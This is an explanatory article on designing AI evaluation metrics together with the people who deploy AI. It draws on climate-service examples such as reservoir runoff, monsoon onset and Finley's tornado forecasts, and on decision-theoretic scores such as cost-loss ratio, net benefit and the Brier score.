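# Designing AI evaluation metrics with the people who deploy AI: what climate services show, and whether tailored benchmarks serve deployment decisions

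## What is a co-produced metric?

A co-produced metric is a measure that the people who make a forecast or test design with the people who rely on it. The idea comes from climate services, where forecasters try to supply information that people can use to plan. Some researchers now design tests of artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, with the clinicians, lawyers or journalists who would use a system at work.

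Some water managers on the Upper Colorado River want a full reservoir on 1 July and plan the year's supply from the level they expect on that date. They need an estimate of cumulative runoff, the total water that will have come off the land by then. Jagannathan, Jones and Ray point out in *The Making of a Metric* (2021) that climate modellers mostly check their models on broader quantities, such as average temperature and rainfall. Average rainfall matters to these managers, but much of the river's water comes from melting snow, so a model can get the average right and still give a poor estimate of the runoff up to 1 July.

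A hospital thinking of buying an AI tool is in a similar position. Its managers want to know whether the tool is safe in their clinic, with their patients and staff, but they often get an exam score instead. According to Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, the medical AI company OpenEvidence announced a score of 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and people shared the result widely as evidence of the platform's ability. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now routinely come close to full marks on such exams, yet *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes the exams as a poor reflection of how complex and varied clinical practice is. Kucharski asks whether people would have treated a bad result as a weakness to fix or dismissed the exam as unrepresentative. A score that everyone would dismiss if it were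 low can't help the hospital much with its decision.

### From supply to co-production

A climate service is climate information supplied to help with a decision, such as when to plant or how to run a reservoir. The European Commission's definition, which Bremer, Wardekker and colleagues quote in *Toward a multi-faceted conception of co-production of climate services* (2019), also includes economic analysis and advice on good practice. The producer makes the forecast or, in AI, the evaluation. The user is the person or organisation that relies on it to make a decision. In AI, the most important user is usually the deployer, an organisation such as a hospital or law firm that decides whether and how to use a system. Affected people, such as patients and clients, bear the results without making the decision. These roles can overlap. Bremer and colleagues note that some companies are both users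 and producers because they take climate data from others and rework it for new purposes.

Climate services grew out of what scientists could supply. Many of the early providers were public bodies, such as national weather services and research institutes. From the late 1980s, they could also offer improved predictions of El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather around the world. In 2001 the US National Research Council called for "timely delivery of useful products" to people managing climate risks, and an international programme, the Global Framework for Climate Services, later pursued the same goal. The science improved a good deal, but this didn't necessarily lead to better planning.

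*Narrowing the climate information usability gap* (Lemos, Kirchhoff and Ramprasad, 2012) describes the problem as a gap between information that producers think is useful and information that users can act on. Producers do research they believe users need, but they don't know how users make decisions, so the results go unused. Users may not know what information is available, or may expect more than the science can provide. Whether they use information depends on how well they think it fits their decision, how compatible it is with their existing knowledge and routines, and how much and how well they interact with its producers.

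*What can climate services learn from the broader services literature?* (Alexander and Dessai, 2019) reports that other researchers have traced the gap to services that start from the science and not from demand. It cites a review of 101 descriptions that climate services gave of themselves in 2012. More than half of the providers mentioned no specific users and no engagement with users in developing the service, though some may have talked to users without saying so. Still, the pattern seems to have lasted. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sector that remains largely "supply push", in which providers make products before users have said what they want.

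Researchers proposed co-production as the remedy, meaning repeated joint work in which producers and users together define what they need to know and how to judge it. Jagannathan and colleagues argue that asking users what they want and then building it is rarely enough, because managers may not know in advance which quantity would help them, and scientists may not know whether their models can supply it with reasonable accuracy. Suppose a city wants to know how often rain will overwhelm its sewers. The engineers know roughly what the sewers can take, and the modellers know which kinds of rainfall their models handle well. Someone has to combine that knowledge to arrive at a rainfall rate worth forecasting. *Co-production of climate services* (2025), a paper by researchers and practitioners, gives this as one of its examples, along with the heat that stunts a crop and the snowpack too thin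 for skiing. It doesn't count collecting people's opinions as co-production unless a sustained relationship and joint results come of it.

### Two meanings of "metric"

Climate scientists use "metric", "indicator", "statistic" and "skill score" more or less interchangeably, as Reed, Goldenson and colleagues observe in *Metrics as tools for bridging climate science and applications* (2022). This hides a distinction that matters a lot for AI. A metric can be either the quantity someone wants to know, such as the date the rains start, or the score a forecasting system gets for predicting that quantity.

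The Indian monsoon shows the difference well. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, built a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI weather models for farmers who have to decide when to plant. Their quantity is the local onset of the monsoon. They started from an agricultural definition with two conditions:

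- Onset is the first wet day (at least 1 mm of rain) of the first five-day wet spell after 1 April that brings as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place.
- No ten-day dry spell, with less than 5 mm in total, may follow within the next 30 days.

The dry-spell condition guards against false starts, when an early burst of rain makes seeds germinate and the seedlings then die in the dry spell that follows. But checking it requires a forecast that extends 30 days past the onset, which is at or beyond the limit of weather models. Masiwal and colleagues therefore replaced it with a condition based on when the monsoon usually reaches Kerala, at India's southern tip. The quantity in their benchmark is already a compromise between what farmers would like to know and what models can forecast.

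They then had to choose scores. Mean absolute error is the average number of days between the forecast onset and the actual one. The miss rate measures how often the forecast fails to catch an onset, and the false alarm rate measures how often it would lead farmers to plant much too early. A model can have a low average error and still do badly on misses and false alarms, so people who agree on the quantity to forecast can still disagree about which model is best. For example, a farmer without savings could lose the whole crop to a false alarm, and may reasonably prefer a model with fewer false alarms even if its average error is somewhat higher.

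In AI, "metric" nearly always means the score, and the quantity to be measured is left implicit in the test's tasks. An exam score counts correct answers to exam questions, but the hospital might care about something different, such as how many patients its staff send home with the tool's help who should have gone to the emergency department. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a procedure for making the quantity explicit. They call the result a construct, meaning an explicit definition of the property, behaviour or outcome that an evaluation should capture. In their worked example, a rail operator wants an AI system to screen job applicants. The question "is this tool creating rework for my staff?" leads to the construct of productivity, and the worry that employees are leaning on the tool and losing skills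 leads to the construct of over-reliance.

Their procedure is designed to stop before the final scores. Joint work like this can settle which quantity to measure and leave the scoring to evaluators. It can also settle only the scoring. For example, a hospital might accept a developer's test cases as they are but work with the developer to decide how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed emergency. Sometimes the same work does both, as when managers use runoff on 1 July for planning and scientists use it to test their climate models.

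### Tailored without users in the room

A metric that a producer fits to a decision without involving users is user-tailored but not co-produced. The monsoon benchmark is an example. Masiwal and colleagues took their definition of onset from earlier agricultural research and used studies of how farmers respond to forecasts to choose which errors to count.

In the companion paper, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) went further by reasoning alone. They used decision theory to work out what a useful forecast must look like when the forecaster can't see each farmer's circumstances. A 30% chance that the first rains are a false start may be too risky for a family that lives off its crop but acceptable to one with a wage coming in. A plain "plant" or "wait" can't serve both families, whereas a reliable probability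 lets each of them decide. Aitken and colleagues also concluded that a forecast has to improve on what farmers already know, including that the rains haven't started yet. Farmers took part in focus groups that helped make the probability messages easier to understand, but this role did not extend to choosing the quantity to forecast or the score used to judge it. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent the resulting forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states.

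The size of that audience is a fair argument for tailoring. Lemos and colleagues warn that intensive joint work is expensive and hard to sustain, and that there are far too few producers to build a close relationship with every user. They treat customisation, which they define as adjustments at the end of the production process, as one way to make existing information more usable. The risk is that the producer fits the metric to a user who doesn't exist. Bremer and colleagues mention work on "imagined users", and an AI developer could similarly design a careful test for an imagined doctor with plenty of time to check every answer. This risk looks modest when earlier research has documented the decision well, as with planting dates, but it seems harder for a producer to manage alone when much of the relevant knowledge hasn't been written down.

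Involving users also doesn't guarantee a metric that helps them make decisions. Jagannathan and colleagues found that some of the quantities their water managers and scientists identified together, such as how far the snowpack departs from its historical average, were more useful for understanding a watershed than for making decisions about it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both weather modelling and AI, specialists make measurements that suit their own discipline, and outsiders then have to use them for decisions. Weather modellers have long judged their models on features of the upper-level circulation that farmers don't use in planting decisions. Many organisations that adopt AI have no evaluation team of their own, as Holmes and colleagues point out, so they rely on ready-made tests that weren't designed for their questions. In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI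 tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the researcher Deborah Raji says that people choose to deploy medical AI based on information that doesn't represent the deployment. Raji suggests, among other things, interviewing domain experts about how the work is really done, an idea already familiar in climate services.

AI researchers can also use participatory methods. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes consultation from "participatory co-creation", in which the people concerned work with designers from the start and later help monitor the system. But according to Holmes and colleagues, AI teams have used such methods mainly to design systems and much less to design the tests.

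Besides climate services, AI evaluation could learn from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from these fields: metrics must apply to real-world performance, evaluators must keep refining them, and someone has to build and pay for the institutions that do the testing. Car safety is an example of this refinement. The industry first blamed drivers, and the response was driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. When accidents kept rising, attention moved to seatbelts and the car's "crashworthiness", an idea that in Europe later grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Medicine shows why testing has to continue after release. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led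 to a warning and adjusted dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

Weidinger and colleagues want a similar loop for AI. If monitoring showed that AI-written code runs correctly but that people often misunderstand and misapply it, evaluators could add a test of how readable the code is. These precedents are strongest where nearly everyone agrees on the harm, as with a crash or a poisoning. Climate services have more experience with users who want different things and can't easily say what they want.

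The comparison between climate services and AI is imperfect in several ways, however. A public weather service can often make, check and deliver a forecast itself. In AI, one company may develop the model, a university or government institute may evaluate it, and a hospital may deploy it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has separate interview questions for each role. Developers explain which metrics they used for real-world contexts, deployers explain how they determine who benefits and who is harmed, and leaders say how much the system improves on what came before. A benchmark designer who works closely with clinicians may still have no say over how the developer changes the model next. This is a difference of degree, because climate services also divide work among organizations, with private firms turning public climate data into products for banks and city governments.

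Co-producing metrics is harder for general-purpose models because they have so many uses. A runoff forecast has only a few, while a single hospital may use the same language model to suggest diagnoses, draft visit notes and write leaflets for patients. Developers make these systems open-ended on purpose, and Weidinger and colleagues argue that this pushes evaluators towards vague targets such as "general intelligence". Nobody can co-produce a metric for every use, so someone has to choose which uses deserve the effort.

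Co-production may also be too slow for AI. Jagannathan and colleagues needed about a year of workshops, calls and emails to arrive at their metrics, while Weidinger and colleagues write that AI researchers expect a new benchmark to lose much of its usefulness within a few months. This may matter less than it seems, because a jointly defined quantity can outlive many models even though the test cases and scores need constant renewal. A hospital, for example, will want to know about missed emergencies whichever model it buys. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) recommends evaluating outcomes rather than models for much the same reason.

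The deepest difference is probably that the way people use an AI system changes its results. A farmer's use of a forecast doesn't change the rainfall, so Masiwal and colleagues could run their models on seasons as far back as 1965 and score them against rain gauges, without involving farmers. A hospital has no such archive for an AI tool, because the outcome depends on the tool and the staff together. In the hiring example of Holmes and colleagues, a ranking system influences recruiters partly through which applications they see first, and tired or hurried recruiters may take the names at the top. A test of the rankings alone would miss this effect. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review that found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people and systems interact. Holmes and colleagues therefore have the deployer's team record, for each construct,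 whether evaluators can judge it from the model's outputs or have to watch people using the system.

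## How can a high score mislead a decision?

A forecast can score well and still be of no use to the person relying on it, or even leave them worse off than no forecast at all. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things that people mean when they call a forecast good:

- Consistency is how closely a forecast matches what the forecaster really thinks.
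- Quality is how closely forecasts match what then happens.
- Value is what people gain by using the forecasts in their decisions.

Accuracy, average error and most AI benchmark scores measure quality, but a hospital choosing an AI tool is interested in value. Murphy warned that value doesn't rise in a straight line with quality, and can even fall as the score improves if the score captures only one aspect of quality. As with the monsoon forecasts, a model with a lower average error can be the worse choice for someone who can't tolerate a false alarm.

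Consistency can also suffer, because forecasts depend on more than what forecasters believe. At the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, forecasters start from an automated estimate of the chance of a thunderstorm. Over most of the tropics in summer, they raise it to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, which puts a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) describes this practice and recommends "proper" scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. But a proper score still measures quality, and it may be a poor guide to a forecast's value for a particular user.

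### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

The classic example is from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, Finley stated whether conditions favoured tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results for March to May:

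| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have done better by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. A letter to *Science* that summer made the same point about what "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could achieve (recounted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). The problem arises whenever an event is rare. Tornadoes came on fewer than 2% of Finley's occasions, so his 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts mostly determine his accuracy.

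Finley did have skill, though. Gilbert calculated how many of the 100 "tornado" forecasts would have been right by chance. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 random forecasts would average about 1.8 hits. Finley had 28, more than 15 times as many.

Within months, Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had each proposed a replacement for accuracy. Gilbert's second measure subtracts the hits expected by chance and gives Finley 0.216 out of 1. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (55%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he gave a false alarm (2.6%), which gives 0.523. Doolittle's measure gives 0.142. Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only skill score in the literature that suits rare and severe events. Even if they are right, a farmer can't decide from a skill score of 0.523 whether to take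 shelter when Finley forecasts a tornado. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth.

### Who gains from the forecasts

The cost-loss model is the standard way to work out this worth. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains it for users of European weather forecasts. Suppose protection against a tornado costs C and prevents a loss L if one strikes. The cost-loss ratio, *c*, is C divided by L. If protection costs $100 and prevents a loss of $1,000, *c* is 0.1.

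It's convenient to count everything in units of the loss, so that an unprotected tornado costs 1 and each act of protection costs *c*. Over Finley's 2,803 occasions, a user has three simple strategies:

- Following the forecasts means protecting 100 times and being caught out 23 times, at a total cost of 100*c* + 23.
- Never protecting means being caught out by all 51 tornadoes, at a cost of 51.
- Always protecting costs 2,803*c*.

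The best strategy depends on *c*, as three examples show:

| Cost-loss ratio | Follow the forecasts | Never protect | Always protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23.5 | 51 | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 51 | 280.3 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 51 | 1,401.5 |

Following the forecasts costs less than never protecting when 100*c* + 23 < 51, or *c* is below 0.28. It costs less than always protecting when 100*c* + 23 < 2,803*c*, or *c* is above 23/2,703 (about 0.0085). The forecasts therefore help only users whose protection costs between about 0.85% and 28% of the loss it prevents.

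These limits are also the chances of a tornado after each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and about 0.85% of the "no tornado" forecasts. Protection is worthwhile when the chance of a tornado is greater than *c*. For a user with a ratio of 0.5, the best response to "tornado" is to do nothing, because a 28% chance is too low to justify protection. For a user with a ratio of 0.005, the best response to "no tornado" is to protect anyway, because even a 0.85% chance is too high. Both users do worse by following Finley's forecasts than by ignoring them.

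The model also shows the problem with accuracy, which weights false alarms and misses equally. Regret is the extra cost a user bears compared with someone who knew the future. After a false alarm, the regret is *c*, the price of needless protection. After a miss, it is 1 − *c*, because a user with perfect foresight would still have paid *c* for protection. The two regrets are equal only when *c* is one half. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy is 1 minus twice the average regret at that value of *c*. Finley made 95 errors and the ignoramus would have made 51, so the ignoramus is the better guide for a user whose *c* is one half. When *c* is 0.1, however, following the ignoramus costs 51 and following Finley costs 33.

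Palmer and Richardson compare forecasts on a scale where 1 is the value of perfect foresight and 0 is the value of knowing only how often the event happens. Someone who knows only that would either always protect or never protect, whichever is cheaper. At a ratio of 0.1, that choice costs 51, using Finley's forecasts costs 33 and perfect foresight would cost 5.1. The forecasts therefore save 18 of a possible 45.9 units, or 39%. The share is highest, at 52.3%, for a user whose ratio equals the base rate, the proportion of occasions on which tornadoes occur (about 1.8%). Peirce's score equals this maximum, so it gives the share saved by the user who gains most and overstates the share for users with other ratios.

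Modern forecasts show the same pattern. Palmer and Richardson compared a single high-resolution forecast with an ensemble for predicting rain above 5 mm a day in Europe in the summer of 2014. An ensemble is a set of model runs, and the share of runs that predict the rain gives its probability. The single forecast had no value for users with high or low cost-loss ratios. The ensemble was worth more at every ratio because users can act at whatever probability suits their own costs.

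Loveday and colleagues at the Australian bureau found that whether the meteorologists or the automated system gave better thunderstorm forecasts for tropical waters depended on the probability at which a user would act. A city that cancels its fireworks at a 60% chance of a storm might need a different forecast from a boat owner who stays in harbour at 10%. But when they ran a newer automated system on the same summer, it generally did better than both the meteorologists and the older system. If one system is better for nearly all users, there is less need to know the probability at which each would act.

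### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers have arrived at much the same arithmetic through decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a test or prediction model would improve treatment decisions. Its central quantity is net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *c*/(1 − *c*)) ÷ number of cases

Here *c* is the risk at which a patient or doctor would choose treatment. Suppose a doctor would treat anyone with at least a 10% risk of a disease, so *c* = 0.1. Among ten patients who just reach this threshold, one has the disease and nine don't, so the doctor accepts nine needless treatments for one that is needed. Each false positive therefore counts as one ninth of a true positive, as in the formula.

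Finley's table shows 28 true positives and 72 false positives. At a threshold of 10%, the formula counts the 72 false positives as 8, so the net benefit is 20 out of 2,803 forecasts, or about 7 per 1,000. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. The forecasts do better than this when 28 is greater than 72 × *c*/(1 − *c*), which means *c* is below 0.28. Treating everyone would catch all 51 tornadoes but produce 2,752 false alarms. The forecasts do better than this when they lose less from missing 23 tornadoes than they gain by avoiding 2,680 false alarms, which means *c* is above 0.0085. The cost-loss model gives the same limits. Flores and colleagues prove that this agreement is general, because net benefit is a rescaled form of regret.

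A hospital could use this to choose between AI tools that flag urgent cases. If its staff accept nine needless referrals for each emergency caught, the tools should be compared at a 10% threshold, where a tool with lower accuracy could easily be the better choice.

### When the cost ratio is uncertain

Calculating net benefit requires a threshold, and experts often disagree about what it should be. Flores and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that doctors can offer to women at high risk of breast cancer. The historical standard was to treat women whose estimated risk exceeded 1.66%. The US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends a threshold of 3%, and many researchers use 2%.

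The Brier score can deal with this uncertainty by averaging over thresholds. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Suppose the forecast is 30% and the event occurs. Users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.3 protected themselves and have no regret, while those above 0.3 have a regret of 1 − *c*. Averaged over all ratios from 0 to 1, the regret is 0.245, half of 0.7 squared. If the event doesn't occur, the users below 0.3 protected themselves for nothing and have a regret of *c*, so the average is 0.045, half of 0.3 squared. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

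Such a population is rarely realistic. In the tamoxifen case, it would include women who want the drug only if their risk of cancer is above 90%. Medical statisticians criticised the Brier score for this reason, and Flores and colleagues responded with a version that averages only over a plausible range. They first move every prediction outside the range to the nearest end. For example, if the range is 1.66% to 3%, predictions of 40% and 90% both become 3%, because every user in the range would choose treatment either way. They then take the squared errors, subtract the error that even a perfect forecaster would have after this adjustment, and divide by the width of the range.

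One test of the bounded score compared four models that predict breast cancer. Three had an ordinary Brier score of 0.0263, where lower is better. The fourth, adjusted for decisions at around 2% risk, scored much worse, at 0.0415. On the bounded score, the fourth model was the best, with 0.000545 against 0.000662 for the others. Its regret was about 18% lower for the people who might take the drug. The test was a calculation on existing records from one dataset, so it shows that the choice of score can reverse a ranking, but not that any patient would do better.

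Flores and colleagues also reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Among the papers with classifiers that sort cases into two groups, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which specialises in fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, the most common metric was AUC-ROC, which appeared in 78.8%. It measures how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This makes sense when a hospital has to fill a limited but varying number of beds from the top of a ranked list. When there is no such limit, the AUC averages over different assumptions about how harmful a missed case is relative to a false alarm. It weights each assumption by how often the model gives scores near the matching decision threshold, so the harm assigned to missing a cancer depends on the model being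 evaluated. The Brier score and similar measures appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

A language model read the papers, a stronger one checked the papers with classifiers, and people checked only a handful. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the preference for accuracy and AUC is too large for small reading errors to explain. It is harder to say whether using these scores was a mistake in each paper. The review recorded which scores the papers used, and a paper comparing two training methods may not be meant to inform any particular decision, in which case the mistake comes when someone uses its accuracy figure to decide on a deployment.

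### When the benchmark measures something else

Finley's critics checked his tornado forecasts against actual tornadoes. Many AI benchmarks measure something further from the decision. For example, a hospital may see a model's exam results when it wants to know about missed emergencies. A better scoring method may not help much, because the exam didn't measure those.

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give an exact condition for when benchmark evidence settles a decision. A benchmark is "deployment-complete" for a decision only if candidates with identical evidence always call for the same action. Suppose two medical models give identical answers on an exam, but one of them sends too many emergencies home when it talks to real patients. The hospital should accept one and reject the other, but it can't tell from the exam which to reject. Any average, ranking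 or confidence estimate calculated from the exam answers will also be the same for both models, so the hospital has to measure something else.

In a simulation, Mansouri and Arai assumed a model with no error on the benchmark and varied how much the decision depended on something the benchmark didn't measure. When this dependence was strongest, the benchmark settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates.

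Their main example with real data is from JARVIS, a public collection of materials science benchmarks. They took 15 models that predict a material's formation energy, roughly the energy absorbed or released when the material forms from its elements. The decision was whether a different property, the material's band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can conduct electricity), is above one electronvolt. When they classified each material by the majority among materials with similar predicted formation energies, 20.3% of the decisions were false. They then made a decision only if all the similar materials were on the same side of the one-electronvolt threshold, and looked up the band gap of each remaining material. False decisions fell to 0.128%.

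That fall is less impressive than it sounds, because the stricter rule decided only 2.46% of cases immediately and sent all the others for measurement, which gave the right answer by design. The remaining errors all came from the immediate decisions, so about one in twenty of these was wrong. The procedure is also worthwhile only if a measurement costs less than 20.7% as much as a false decision. Still, a buyer can use this break-even price to decide how much to spend on finding out what the benchmark leaves unanswered.

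A related experiment on 187 materials tested ways to choose an extra measurement. The measurement that Mansouri and Arai's method selected settled 72.0% of cases, with false decisions on 0.54% of all the materials tested. The measurement most similar to the benchmark settled 15.1%, with false decisions on 3.69%. But the method selected another way of calculating the band gap, and the alternative was formation energy with random noise added, so most materials scientists would have made the same choice without the method.

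The condition is very strict, because a single exception makes a whole group mixed. In the second main dataset, Tox21, which is from toxicology, Mansouri and Arai used seven laboratory tests to predict the result of another test on the same compounds. Although 97.9% of the data was mixed, going with the majority in each group gave a false decision only 1.19% of the time. Further testing reduced this to 0.027%, but it was worthwhile only if a test cost less than about 1.2% of what a false decision cost. Finley's forecasts also fail the condition, since tornadoes followed some forecasts of both kinds, but they would still have saved many users money. Mansouri and Arai offer a looser version that accepts a small loss, which is probably closer to what most deployers need.

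They tested the idea in materials science and toxicology, with a small check on images of handwritten digits, but not on language models. The logic applies to language models too, but the audit would be harder to carry out because it requires many candidates for which the right action is already known. A hospital may be choosing between only five models, without knowing how any of them would perform in its clinic.

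### What the user has to supply

All these methods depend on facts that the producer of a forecast or benchmark usually doesn't have. The first is what the user could do. If a clinic's nurses will call back every patient regardless of an AI tool's output, a better tool won't change anything for those patients. The same alert can also justify one action but not another. A phone call takes so little effort that a 2% risk of an emergency is enough to justify it, whereas sending an ambulance might require a 20% risk.

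The user must also say how bad each kind of error is. Few people know their cost-loss ratio, but a clinician can usually say how many needless referrals they would accept to catch one emergency. An answer of nine gives a ratio of 0.1. Flores and colleagues suggest asking for a lower and an upper limit rather than a single number. The lower limit is the risk below which treatment would do more harm than good, and the upper limit is the risk at which no patient would want to wait for more certainty.

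The base rate matters because it changes how often each forecast is right. Suppose Finley had worked somewhere with ten times as many tornadoes, and had caught the same share of them with the same rate of false alarms when there was no tornado. A "tornado" forecast would then come true 82% of the time, and a tornado would follow about 9% of the "no tornado" forecasts. The forecasts would help users with ratios between about 0.09 and 0.82. Someone with a ratio of 0.05 would gain by following the forecasts where Finley worked but lose by following them in the place with more tornadoes, even with Finley's skill unchanged. An AI tool that helps an emergency department may similarly fail in a general practice, where far fewer patients are in danger.

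Finally, the value of a forecast depends on the baseline, meaning what the user would otherwise rely on. In 1890, Nichols argued that the Signal Service should compare its forecasts with "popular information" from experience and weather signs. Monsoon forecasts likewise have to improve on what farmers already know. The simplest baseline is the base rate. If a fifth of patients have a condition, predicting 20% for every patient gives a Brier score of 0.16, so a model with a score of 0.10 removes 37.5% of the regret. But a clinic with experienced nurses has a much better baseline, and the same model might add nothing.

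These methods work best when there are two outcomes and one decision. Doolittle doubted that any single number could be right for three or more outcomes, and Flores and colleagues leave such cases to future work. A chatbot's answer to a patient could be correct but confusing, or wrong but harmless. Rubric scores give partial credit for such answers, but the weights on their criteria are also judgements about costs. For decisions that can be revised, Millner and Heyen (2017) give the example of an organisation that has to position its resources before a hurricane arrives on Friday and gets better forecasts as the week goes on. The value of Sunday's forecast depends on how much it costs to change plans later, which a single cost-loss ratio leaves out.

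Disagreement about how bad each error is poses a harder problem, because more data may not resolve it. In prostate cancer screening, Flores and colleagues note, patients may agree that survival comes first but disagree about how bad it is to live with the side effects of treatment. A bounded score can accommodate this disagreement if one model is better across the whole range. If one model is better for patients who fear the cancer most and another for those who fear the treatment most, an average hides a choice between the two groups. Errors may also affect the deployer differently from the people the tool is used on. A hospital pays for needless referrals, while a patient bears most of the harm from a missed emergency, so the two could reasonably want different thresholds for the same tool.

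## How do climate scientists and users make a metric together?

Only a forecast's users can tell its producers what it has to do, and learning this from them is hard even when they are engineers. Jagannathan and colleagues describe this process in detail for Project Hyperion, which produced the 1 July runoff metric for the Upper Colorado.

The US Department of Energy funded Hyperion to find out which regional climate datasets are good enough for which water management decisions. The project brought together scientists from nine research institutions and managers from 12 water agencies in four watersheds: the Sacramento and San Joaquin in California, the Upper Colorado, South Florida, and the Susquehanna, which drains into Chesapeake Bay. Over about a year, they held workshops, focus groups and quarterly calls.

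The managers wanted metrics that would make them change how they plan or run their reservoirs, drains and other infrastructure, while the scientists wanted to test their models on something that matters outside climate science. Still, conditions for working together were unusually good. Most of the scientists were committed to producing information that managers could use, and the managers were highly expert in engineering, hydrology or another science. The project had also chosen managers who were interested and willing to give their time.

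### Why asking was not enough

The project asked the managers directly which quantities they needed projections for. Managers in California named water supply and floods as the main issues, and snowpack, snowmelt, streamflow, dry spells and rainfall as the quantities to examine. These answers were a useful start but weren't specific enough. To calculate "dry spells", for example, a modeller needs to know how dry and for how long. The managers weren't used to expressing their concerns as thresholds and formulas, and they didn't always know what the scientists could offer.

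"Peak streamflow" caused particular trouble. Everyone took it to be a metric until the scientists began working out how to model it and had to ask what "peak" meant. It could be the highest daily flow, the upper end of the whole distribution of flows, or any flow above a certain threshold, and each would give different results. Asking the managers to be more specific didn't help, and the scientists couldn't explain clearly how specific a metric had to be.

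Hyperion had three boundary spanners, people whose main job was to translate and mediate between the two groups. They broke the stalemate by asking the scientists for examples of metrics that were precise enough to model. The group then developed a hierarchy with four levels:

- The issue is the management problem, such as flooding.
- The phenomenon is the part of the climate or water cycle behind the problem, such as rainfall.
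- The aspect is the feature of the phenomenon that matters for the decision, such as extreme rainfall.
- The metric is a quantity with an unambiguous formula that scientists can apply to both observations and model output.

In this scheme, peak streamflow is an aspect, one step short of a metric. These are some of the metrics that the group eventually agreed on, with the uses that managers had in mind:

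| Watershed | Issue | Phenomenon | Aspect | Metric | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Flooding | Streamflow | Peak flow | How often rain falls on snow, and how much runoff follows | Running reservoirs |
| South Florida | Flooding | Rainfall | Extreme rainfall | Rainfall over one, three and up to seven days that is expected once in 10, 25, 50 or 100 years | Designing drainage |
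| Upper Colorado | Water supply | Streamflow | Low flow | Seven-day low flow that is expected once in 10 years | Issuing permits to discharge or withdraw water |
| Susquehanna | Water supply | Streamflow | Peak flow | October to March high flows, with a three-year duration and a 10-year frequency | Monitoring water quality in Chesapeake Bay |

The Susquehanna metric shows how much work an exact definition can take:

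1. In answer to direct questions, the managers explained that runoff mattered because of the nutrients and sediment involved.
2. A discussion of how they use runoff in planning narrowed this to hydrological extremes.
3. The hierarchy showed that "extremes" was only an aspect. Further questions revealed that the managers meant flows above certain thresholds.
4. The group then worked out which thresholds affect water quality management in the region, and arrived at the October to March high flows.

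The metric is roughly the level that October to March flow, taken over three years, reaches about once a decade. A modeller can calculate it from river gauges and from a climate model and compare the two. A model might do well on this metric and badly on the highest daily flows, or the reverse, because one violent storm could set a record for daily flow but hardly change a three-year figure.

The same hierarchy could help with AI. A hospital that worries about missed emergencies has named an aspect but not yet a metric. Someone still has to decide which conditions count as emergencies, and how soon after being sent home a patient must return for the case to count as a miss.

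### Indirect ways of asking

Jagannathan and colleagues classify the hierarchy as an indirect method because it draws out knowledge that people have but can't easily state. Software developers use indirect questioning to find out what a program's users need, but it is less common in climate work. The Hyperion team developed three other indirect methods, partly by trial and error.

One approach was to start from a planning goal or problem and leave the science for later. The 1 July metric began when managers were asked about their goals for streamflow and some said they wanted a full reservoir on that date. Recent problems were also a good starting point, and the group discussed events such as Hurricane Irma and the failure at Oroville Dam in California. One manager described a flood involving an ice jam in early spring, after warm weather and heavy rain had melted the snow quickly. This led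 the group to ask whether the frequency of rain falling on snow, and the resulting runoff, could help managers prepare for such floods.

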